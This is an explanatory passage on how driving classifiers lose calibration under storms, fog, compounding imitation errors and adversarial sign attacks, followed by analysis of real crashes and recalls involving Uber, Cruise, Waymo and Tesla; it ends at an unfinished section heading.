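Suppose the classifier is calibrated on roads where 0.1% of approaches are impassable, and it assigns a 0.2% probability that the road ahead is impassable. (All the figures in this storm example are invented.) Under the costs used earlier, the car continues because this probability is below the 0.28% threshold.

In odds, Bayes' rule multiplies the usual odds of a flood by the likelihood ratio of the image. The reported odds are about twice the usual odds, so this image is about twice as common on impassable roads as on passable ones. Now a storm raises the share of impassable approaches to 5%. If impassable and passable roads each look the same as before, the image still has a likelihood ratio of about 2, and the correct odds are

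$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 2 \approx 0.105$$

which is a probability of about 9.5%. The car should stop. Continuing has an expected loss of about 95, against 9 for stopping. But the classifier still reports 0.2%, because the image contains no sign that floods have become more common.

Engineers could adjust the thresholds instead of the probabilities. During this storm, the car should stop whenever the classifier's flood probability is above about 0.05%, compared with 2.6% in ordinary weather. With a flood rate of 5%, it should stop unless the image gives clear evidence that the road is passable.

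Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of values. If $\pi_k$ is the frequency of value $k$ in the training data and $\pi'_k$ its frequency in use, the corrected probability is

$$p'_k = \frac{(\pi'_k / \pi_k)\, p_k}{\sum_j (\pi'_j / \pi_j)\, p_j}$$

Elkan's correction for training data with extra flood images is the same formula for two values.

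The formula is exact only if each value looks the same as before, and this condition can fail because of how engineers define the values. For example, "passable" includes both dry road and shallow water, and a storm changes the proportions of the two. The next table applies the formula to all three values separately.

| | Dry | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual frequency | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
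| Frequency in the storm | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Reported for this image | 50% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| Corrected | 7.9% | 89.5% | 2.5% |

The probability of deep water is now 2.5% instead of 9.5%, because shallow water has become seven times as common and fits this image well. The car therefore slows instead of stopping. The error can also go the other way. If the classifier had reported 99% dry, 0.8% shallow and 0.2% deep, the three-value correction would give deep water a probability of 12.8%.

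*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses this problem by dividing each class into unknown subclasses. It assumes that the data change only in how common each subclass is. This assumption would hold for a storm that brings more shallow water, but not for rain that makes every kind of road look different.

### Estimating how common floods have become

The correction requires the new frequencies, and nobody labels the roads during a storm. One older method uses the confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm on 90% of impassable roads and 5% of passable ones. If a share $q$ of approaches is impassable, the share with an alarm is

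$$0.9q + 0.05(1 - q) = 0.05 + 0.85q$$

A fleet that gets alarms on 9.25% of its approaches can solve this for $q$ and find that 5% are impassable.

Saerens and colleagues propose a method that uses the probabilities instead of the labels. It starts with the training frequencies and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Correct the probabilities for every new image, using the current estimate of the frequencies.
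2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the images, and use the result as the new estimate.

In one test on artificial data, a network was trained on equal numbers of two classes and then applied where one class made up only 10% of cases. A new method estimated that share at 14.7% on average, compared with 18.1% for the confusion-matrix method. Correcting the network's outputs with the new method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true class frequencies. On diabetes records, the correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. A statistical test for changes in class frequencies, also run on the artificial data, detected a change in every run where there was one and in none where there wasn't.

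Saerens and colleagues state three assumptions: the classifier's original probabilities are reasonably accurate, each class looks the same in the new data, and there are enough new cases. A storm makes all three less likely to hold. If rain raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9.25% while floods stayed rare, the confusion-matrix method would estimate that about 5% of roads were impassable, and the fleet would stop all over the city. If rain instead hid half the floods, so that alarms occurred on only 45% of impassable roads, the method would estimate that about 2.4% of roads were impassable when the true figure was 5%.

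The number of cases also matters more for floods than it did in these tests. Saerens and colleagues found little effect from reducing the new data to 100 cases, but the rarer class made up 20% of those cases and the results were averaged over ten runs. A fleet would have only one sample from each storm. With 200 approaches in an evening and a true flood rate of 5%, the confusion-matrix estimate would typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points, or half the true value. The flood might end before the fleet had collected enough data.

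A weather service's rough estimate of the rate could still be useful. If the true rate in the storm is 5% and engineers assume 2%, adjusting for the assumed rate raises the classifier's reported probability from 0.2% to 3.9%, and the car stops as it should.

### Confidence on distorted images

No such formula exists for changes in the images themselves. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of such changes in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by applying 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to two collections of photographs. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger.

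The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted versions. On a quarter of the versions, the error was at least as high as the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
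| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on these photographs, but much less at the upper quartile. It fits a single number to undistorted images. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that a corrected classifier is right 90% of the time in dry weather, with an average confidence of 90%. If its accuracy drops to 60% in night rain but its average confidence drops only to 85%, it is overconfident by 25 points, and the old temperature can't correct that. On a dataset of online advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

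Ensembles did best overall, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone. When the networks give different answers for a blurred photograph, averaging their outputs lowers the confidence. But most of the methods still gave wrong answers with high confidence on images from outside their classes, for example when a network trained on handwritten digits received letters.

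These networks are now old, and artificially distorted photographs are a rough substitute for weather. A newer classifier may well start from better probabilities. But engineers may still measure good calibration on ordinary images and assume that it holds in rain. The results of Ovadia and colleagues give little reason to believe that it does.

### Fog, low sun and distance

In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, Chaar and Weidl (2026) added artificial fog to driving images from a Waymo dataset and tested object detection at five levels, from clear to very heavy fog. In very heavy fog, recall was 0.076, so the detector found about one object in 13. Training a separate model for that level of fog raised recall to 0.232.

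The specialised model triples recall but still misses more than three quarters of the objects. The approach also adds a classification problem, because the car must judge how thick the fog is before it can choose a model. Recall doesn't measure calibration, so these figures don't show whether the detector's confidence fell along with its performance.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares several adverse conditions in simulation and on real roads, using an ensemble of models and treating disagreement between them as a sign of weakness. Poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, had the greatest effect. Performance also suffered more the farther away the object was. This combination is a problem for the car approaching water, which must decide whether to brake while the water is still far away.

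Two common remedies for fog are to train the detector on foggy images, or to remove the fog from each image with a separate program and pass the result to an ordinary detector. *FogDrive* (2026) provides a way to compare them. It contains about 660 simulated scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The roads and objects are identical in all four versions, so any change in a detector's results must come from the fog, whereas recordings from foggy and clear days would also differ in traffic and location.

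In the thickest of these fogs, better perception can't help a fast car much. At 40 mph, the car in the example needs about 49 metres to react and stop. With 50 metres of visibility, it would have to recognise the flood almost as soon as it appeared. At 20 mph it needs only about 14 metres, so it could still stop in time after several mistakes.

A car can slow down in response to poor sensor data only if its software detects the problem. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) therefore uses real driving data from bad weather to test, as well as object recognition, whether a model can estimate how reliable each sensor is and whether it selects more cautious actions when the sensors are unreliable.

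Comparable recent figures seem scarcer for rain, snow and glare than for fog. Results for fog are a weak guide to those conditions, because fog fades the whole image, while glare can erase one part and leave the rest sharp.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A car can also create a distribution shift through its own driving. Suppose a classifier learned from recordings of human drivers who noticed floods early and stopped 15 metres short of them, so the recordings contain no images of flood water from 8 metres away at 30 mph. A car that fails to detect the water from a distance soon gets that view, and the classifier is more likely to make another mistake. The taxiing network described earlier similarly performed worse away from the centreline.

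Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this effect in programs that learn to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

A program $\hat{\pi}$ copies an expert $\pi^*$. The probability that the program chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets, is $\varepsilon$. Each decision costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive with $T$ decisions.

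The squared term arises because the program may never recover from an error. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the program makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it incurs the maximum loss at each of the $T - t + 1$ remaining steps.

On a drive with 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1% per decision, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1 if each error affects only one step. If the first error ruins the rest of the drive, the expected number is about 4.9, and it rises to about 19 for a drive twice as long. The upper bound is 10 for the shorter drive and 40 for the longer one.

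The bound is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach quadratic growth. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, the extra cost is much lower. It is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. In this version, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. The value of $u$ is small on a straight, empty road, where a driver can steer back, but large just before floodwater, where no driver can recover after missing the last chance to brake.

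The bound also suits a short list of actions, such as continue, slow and stop, better than it suits steering. A program almost never picks exactly the same steering angle as the expert, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound becomes useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle by itself after a disturbance. For example, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

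One proof that imitation can fail uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data. The expert's way of steadying one would destabilise the other, so a program that imitates the expert closely will fail on at least one of them. The result applies to programs whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and contain at most a simple kind of randomness. Varied expert data can prevent the problem in some cases, and planning several actions at a time helped in simulation. The two systems were deliberately made difficult, so the proof shows that this failure is possible but doesn't predict how an ordinary car will behave.

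### Feedback measured at junctions

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how feedback affects end-to-end driving models. On recorded frames, where every plan starts from the human driver's position, four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the same models had to drive turns themselves in realistic simulators, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator. The simulated turns differed from the recorded ones, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

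A more direct comparison used one model, called garage. Its planned path went outside a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions in a junction, and on 12% when it started from positions it had reached by its own driving.

Small errors in the car's direction caused many of the failed turns. Gao and colleagues turned the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction, and three models then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed. Each model failed these turns only when the car pointed to one side, and that side differed between models. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused only one failure in 176 runs. In another test, they repeated 71 failed turns but rotated each plan to cancel the car's error in direction, usually by less than 2 degrees. The car then completed 36 of the turns, compared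 with three when they rotated the plans by the same angles in random directions.

On straight roads, the cars usually steered back after drifting. In one simulator, four of the models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns of the same length. This fits well with the theory that errors compound where the car has little time or room to recover.

The standard remedy, which Ross and colleagues call *DAgger*, is to let the program drive, have an expert label the right action in each situation it reaches, and retrain it on all the data. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) gives another reason to do this. In simulated driving, a model called SimLingo came much closer to collisions than the driving in its training data did, so it had seen few examples of the situations where it most needed to act well.

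Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to a lane-keeping model. In the simulator used for training, training on recordings raised the model's pass rate from 19% to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%. The recorded human drives passed every turn there. The extra situations accounted for part of DAgger's gain, since leaving them out lowered the pass rate by 9 points. Gao and colleagues also pushed the car off its line and trained it to return. The model got better at recovering from those pushes, but not at the turns it drove by itself. The errors engineers choose to add may differ from the ones a car makes.

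### When someone chooses the conditions

People can also alter a road sign or other object to fool a classifier. This is also a distribution shift, but an adversary chooses the conditions because the classifier fails in them. A low average error rate then offers little protection. In the invented fleet, the misjudged approaches barely affect the overall ECE, but a car that met only those approaches would have an ECE of 8%.

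An attack can fool a detector without endangering the vehicle. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reproduced published attacks on stop-sign detection and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases, yet the car never crossed the stop line illegally in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The detectors still recognised the sign often enough while there was time to brake, and the tracking software kept tracking it through the missed frames.

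That result depends on the attack and on the car. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. With other tracking and braking settings, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average.

Pedestrians were at much greater risk. An existing attack on pedestrian detection led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. The collision rate, averaged over three detectors, rose from 7% at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph.

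The simulation probably understates the danger of the stop-sign attacks. It dropped detections independently at random, at a rate that depended on distance. Real misses of an altered sign are likely to come in runs, and long runs cause tracking software to lose an object.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on the commercial sign recognition in four real car models from leading US brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But some functions of some cars failed every time, so the low average doesn't mean that every car is safe.

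One likely reason for the low rate is that many commercial systems store a sign once they have recognised it and keep it until the car has passed. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could recognise it, whereas a false sign needs to be recognised only once. If there are ten such moments, and the system has an independent 90% chance of missing the real sign at each, it will miss the sign entirely 35% of the time. A false sign with a 10% chance of being recognised at each moment will be recognised 65% of the time over the same ten moments.

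A flood classifier with this kind of memory would have the same trade-off as the controller that brakes at the first report. The commercial tests measured whether driver-assistance systems recognised a sign, so they don't show how a driverless car would have responded.

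## What have failures on public roads shown?

Crash investigations and recall filings offer evidence on whether failures in traffic come from the sensor, the label, the stated probability or the controller's response. Investigators and companies describe what the software detected and what the vehicle did, but they almost never publish the probabilities the software assigned. A calibration fault could therefore have caused any of these failures without appearing in the record. NHTSA publishes US recall filings, but the companies write them, and Waymo left the field for the cause empty in those discussed here.

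### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety operator was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

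| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Object is standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Object is standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Object is standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Object is travelling along the next lane |
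| 1.5 | Other | Object is partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Object is moving into the car's path, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |

The sensors gave enough warning for the car to stop. At the first detection, the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. It could have stopped in about 50 metres, even with the moderate braking assumed in the example.

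The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and its changes of label made its predictions of her path worse. It predicted an object's path from the object's label and earlier positions, but ignored those positions whenever the label changed. It then treated an "other" object as stationary, and a vehicle or bicycle as following its lane. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, and a line through her successive positions would have led into the car's path. If the classifier had labelled her a bicycle on every frame, it would have been wrong just as often, but the software would have kept using her earlier positions and might have predicted the collision. A confusion matrix for single frames doesn't capture this difference.

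The controller then held back braking for another second after it detected the emergency. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the controller would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at Uber's limit of about 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

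The NTSB's record therefore contains evidence of faults in the label, the prediction based on it and the controller. The agency gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay.

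### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong type of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data for an investigation commissioned by Cruise. Exponent's technical report (2024) found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact of this kind, but the right response here was to stay still. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's lower legs while the car was dragging her, but the software did not classify or track her as a person under the car. Cruise gave the same account of the misjudged collision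 in its recall filing of November 2023, which covered 950 vehicles.

The evidence suggests that the error was in the label, since the controller carried out the planned response to the type of collision the software had identified. But the planned response also deserves criticism. Pulling over after a minor side impact saves other drivers a short delay, while moving with a person under the car can kill them, so the car should stay still if there is even a small chance that someone is underneath. The published findings don't include the probability that the software assigned to each type of collision, or whether the controller would have used it.

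Cruise changed the software to keep the car still in such cases. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would have encountered such a case by chance. Cruise did not mention in its first reports to regulators that the car had dragged her.

### Waymo and flooded roads, 2026

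On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water, slowed down and drove in. This is the closest real match for the car in the example. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) says this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather and reports no injuries.

In the filing published by NHTSA, Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping after the car detects possibly impassable water on a faster road. This suggests that the controller was at fault, because the perception software had detected the hazard. But that software may have understated the danger, and slowing can be the right response to a small chance of deep water. Waymo has not published the probability, if any, that its software assigned to deep water.

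Waymo restricted its service that same day and decided four days later to recall all 3,791 of its vehicles that could run without a driver. The interim remedy tightened the cars' operating limits through weather-related controls and map changes. It keeps cars away from roads likely to flood, but Waymo's description includes no change in how they detect or respond to water. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company had not supplied a final remedy and must file an amended report. No amended report with a final remedy appears to be public.

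A storm in Atlanta on 20 May was a serious test of the interim remedy. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC, got stuck three times in one Waymo ride. First the car pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt and stayed there for five to ten minutes. Finally it got stuck under a bridge while other cars were getting through in the next lane, which had less water. The usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

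If Knudsen is right about the speed, the second stop differs from the San Antonio event because the perception software probably missed the water or underestimated it. A car that had detected possibly impassable water would be expected to slow down. This is only an inference from a passenger's account, since nobody outside Waymo knows the classifier's output. The church car park shows a different problem, which is that pulling over, a common fallback, is safe only if the car can assess the stopping place. Heavy rain makes that harder too.

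Waymo told AJC that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory went out. The company said official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer a question about how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict. Operating limits based on forecasts can reduce how often a car encounters a flood, but the car still needs to recognise floods that nobody predicted. Waymo said it would improve its cars' ability to detect and avoid flash floods.

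Footage from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stopped in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo said that only one car there needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were held up for a time, but it still suspended service in six cities.

Waymo had trouble with floods again in November, when its cars blocked the flooded San Francisco junctions mentioned earlier. The company suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026), and again five days later. If the cars had stopped because they detected water, their controllers made the opposite error to the controller in San Antonio, but the cars may have been unable to continue. Seven months after the first event, Waymo's main protection against floods was still to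 take its cars off the road.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Passenger Elliot Slade said he saw construction signs and flashing lights and that his car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Police chased the car before it left the freeway. Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day.

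The recall that followed in June covered 3,871 vehicles. In the filing, which NHTSA published in amended form in July, Waymo says that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. That fault lies in the sensor or the classifier, and the sensor seems less likely, since closure signs are designed for drivers to see from a distance. Waymo does not specify in the filing whether the cars in the Bay Area events failed to recognise the zone, had the wrong priorities, or both.

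If its priorities are wrong, a car could recognise cones correctly and still drive between them. For example, its controller might assign a higher risk to a sudden stop in fast traffic than to entering the closed lane. This example is hypothetical, because Waymo has not said which other hazards the cars were avoiding.

Waymo's remedy included new software that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The last change lets the car respond even when the classifier is unsure. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

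The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, described two recent incidents. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder.

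On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the agency said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo also stopped freeway service in other states and said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It planned to continue freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

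Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company described the defect as one where, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. As with the floods, the interim remedy was to keep the cars away while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

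These recurrences show that the June software did not solve the problem, but not why. The software may have handled layouts like those in the spring incidents but failed on different arrangements of cones and signs. Or it may have recognised the closures and still planned a path through them. Outsiders would need the logs to tell these explanations apart and to judge whether the next remedy is likely to work.

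A second recall filed on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. The car should have stayed stopped but did not, which suggests that its software gave too little weight to an instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November. Uber's software made a comparable mistake in Tempe when it ignored where Herzberg had been.

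### School buses and an old rule that became unsafe

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. The company explains how this happened in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's cars already had a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the road.

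So the car could detect the bus correctly, stop for it and still break the law. The car made a wrong prediction, and the controller then acted unsafely because it ranked "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped". The filing gives no sign of a sensor fault. It also shows why engineers can't assume that an unchanged controller remains safe after a change to the software that supplies its information.

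The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. The citations may not cover every illegal pass. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that NHTSA released a November 2025 letter in which the Austin school district alone listed 19 instances.

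In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether this remedy had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after Waymo said it had installed the software, according to The Straits Times. The later violations may have a different cause. For example, the cars may have failed to recognise a bus or its signals, and changing the controller's priorities wouldn't fix that. The NTSB is also investigating a case from January 2026.

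### Tesla and reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras without radar, so glare, fog and dust can degrade its only view of the road. Tesla added software, which it calls degradation detection, that is meant to detect when this view has become too poor and warn the driver.

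NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, and set out its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

The agency found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. It also found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings suggest that the camera images contained too little usable information, and that the monitor then failed to report this in time. A warning just before impact doesn't help a driver who needs a second or more to understand the situation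 and brake.

NHTSA still treats the defect in FSD as alleged and has not ordered a recall. Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla claimed in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", removes the degradation caused by glare.

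The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a rate would also require the miles driven on FSD, preferably in fog and glare. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, but such totals do not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

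NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for almost all the information needed to determine where the fault lies. NHTSA requests the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the monitor, the thresholds at which each version acts, and any changes to those thresholds. It asks how long after an obstruction first appears the system recognises that its view is obscured, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. It also asks how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether that led to more missed detections.

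NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including his claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website says that the system requires active supervision, but a driver who believes the bolder claims may watch the road less closely, which makes a late warning more dangerous. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

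### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the software detected or concluded | What the car did | Faults the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | A person, under changing labels | Held back braking for a second | Label, prediction and controller |
| Cruise, San Francisco | A side impact | Pulled over with a person underneath | Label, and probably the planned response |
| Waymo, San Antonio | Possibly impassable water | Slowed and drove in | Controller, or an understated probability |
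| Waymo, Atlanta | Not public | Entered water at normal speed, according to a passenger | Probably sensor or label |
| Waymo, freeways in spring | Missed closure signs in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area | Drove into closed lanes | Sensor or label, controller, or both |
| Waymo, school buses in 2025 | A bus that the car seemed to be blocking | Moved off too early | Prediction and controller |
| Tesla, nine crashes | Often no loss of visibility until too late | Kept driving with a late warning or none | Sensor and monitor, under investigation |

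In several of these cases, the unsafe action came from a rule engineers had written to prevent a different problem. Uber added its delay to prevent needless braking, Cruise's car pulled over to clear the traffic lane, and Waymo's cars moved off to avoid blocking a bus. In its filing on construction zones, Waymo also mentions other hazards that the cars were avoiding. These rules make sense when the perception software is right, but their designers seem to have given too little weight to the consequences of its errors, even though a short delay does far less harm than hitting someone.

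A software change can permanently remove a fault if engineers have found the right cause, but the closed-lane incidents returned within about four months of the June update. Keeping cars off freeways or out of storms works immediately and doesn't require a diagnosis, but it fails when the hazard appears where nobody expected it, as in Atlanta.

### Can a fleet be safe on average and still keep making the same mistake?

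Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which shows a falling crash rate per million miles for Waymo. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The number of crashes can triple while the rate falls if, for example, a fleet drives four times as many miles and its crash rate drops by a quarter.

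The 95% figure is Waymo's own, and it depends on a fair comparison. A fleet that stays off the road during storms avoids some of the most dangerous miles, so the human figures should exclude those miles too. Waymo offered freeway rides for only about a year, with interruptions, so most of its driving has probably been on city streets, and the average is weaker evidence about freeways. Still, the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the falling crash rate in the newspaper's analysis provides some independent support.

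An average crash rate can mask a rare but serious weakness. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that over 100 million miles human drivers would have 20 serious crashes and a driverless fleet has one, which is 95% fewer. If the fleet also meets 1,000 closed freeway lanes in those miles and drives into 50 of them, and one entry in 100 leads to a serious crash, that adds an expected 0.5 serious crashes. The fleet would still have 92.5% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it would enter one in every 20 closed lanes it met, which would give road workers good reason to object to it.

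Crash statistics also omit mistakes that cause no crash. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November led to a collision, and neither did the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall. Luck may explain part of this. If one closed-lane entry in ten ended in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries.

A human driver's bad habit affects one car, but thousands of Waymo cars run much the same software, so a road layout that causes an error in one is likely to cause it in others. Seven cars entered the Bay Area construction lanes on a single day. Other shared weaknesses can stop many cars at once, as when at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in traffic in one city, which Semafor also mentions. Shared software also lets engineers who find the real cause of an error correct every car within days, which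 nobody can do for human drivers.

The average crash rate helps a city judge whether robotaxis make its streets safer overall, but a regulator deciding whether to allow them on a freeway needs to know how they behave at closures there. So before Waymo's cars can return to California freeways, the DMV requires evidence that they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them correctly, and more safe miles on city streets would not provide that evidence.

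## Can the machine tell when its classifier is no longer reliable?

Tesla's degradation detection is meant to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the warning came too late or not at all. Any monitor can miss a classifier's mistake if the mistake leaves no sign in the monitor's data, and even a correct alarm is useless if the car no longer has room to respond.

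### Four warning signs

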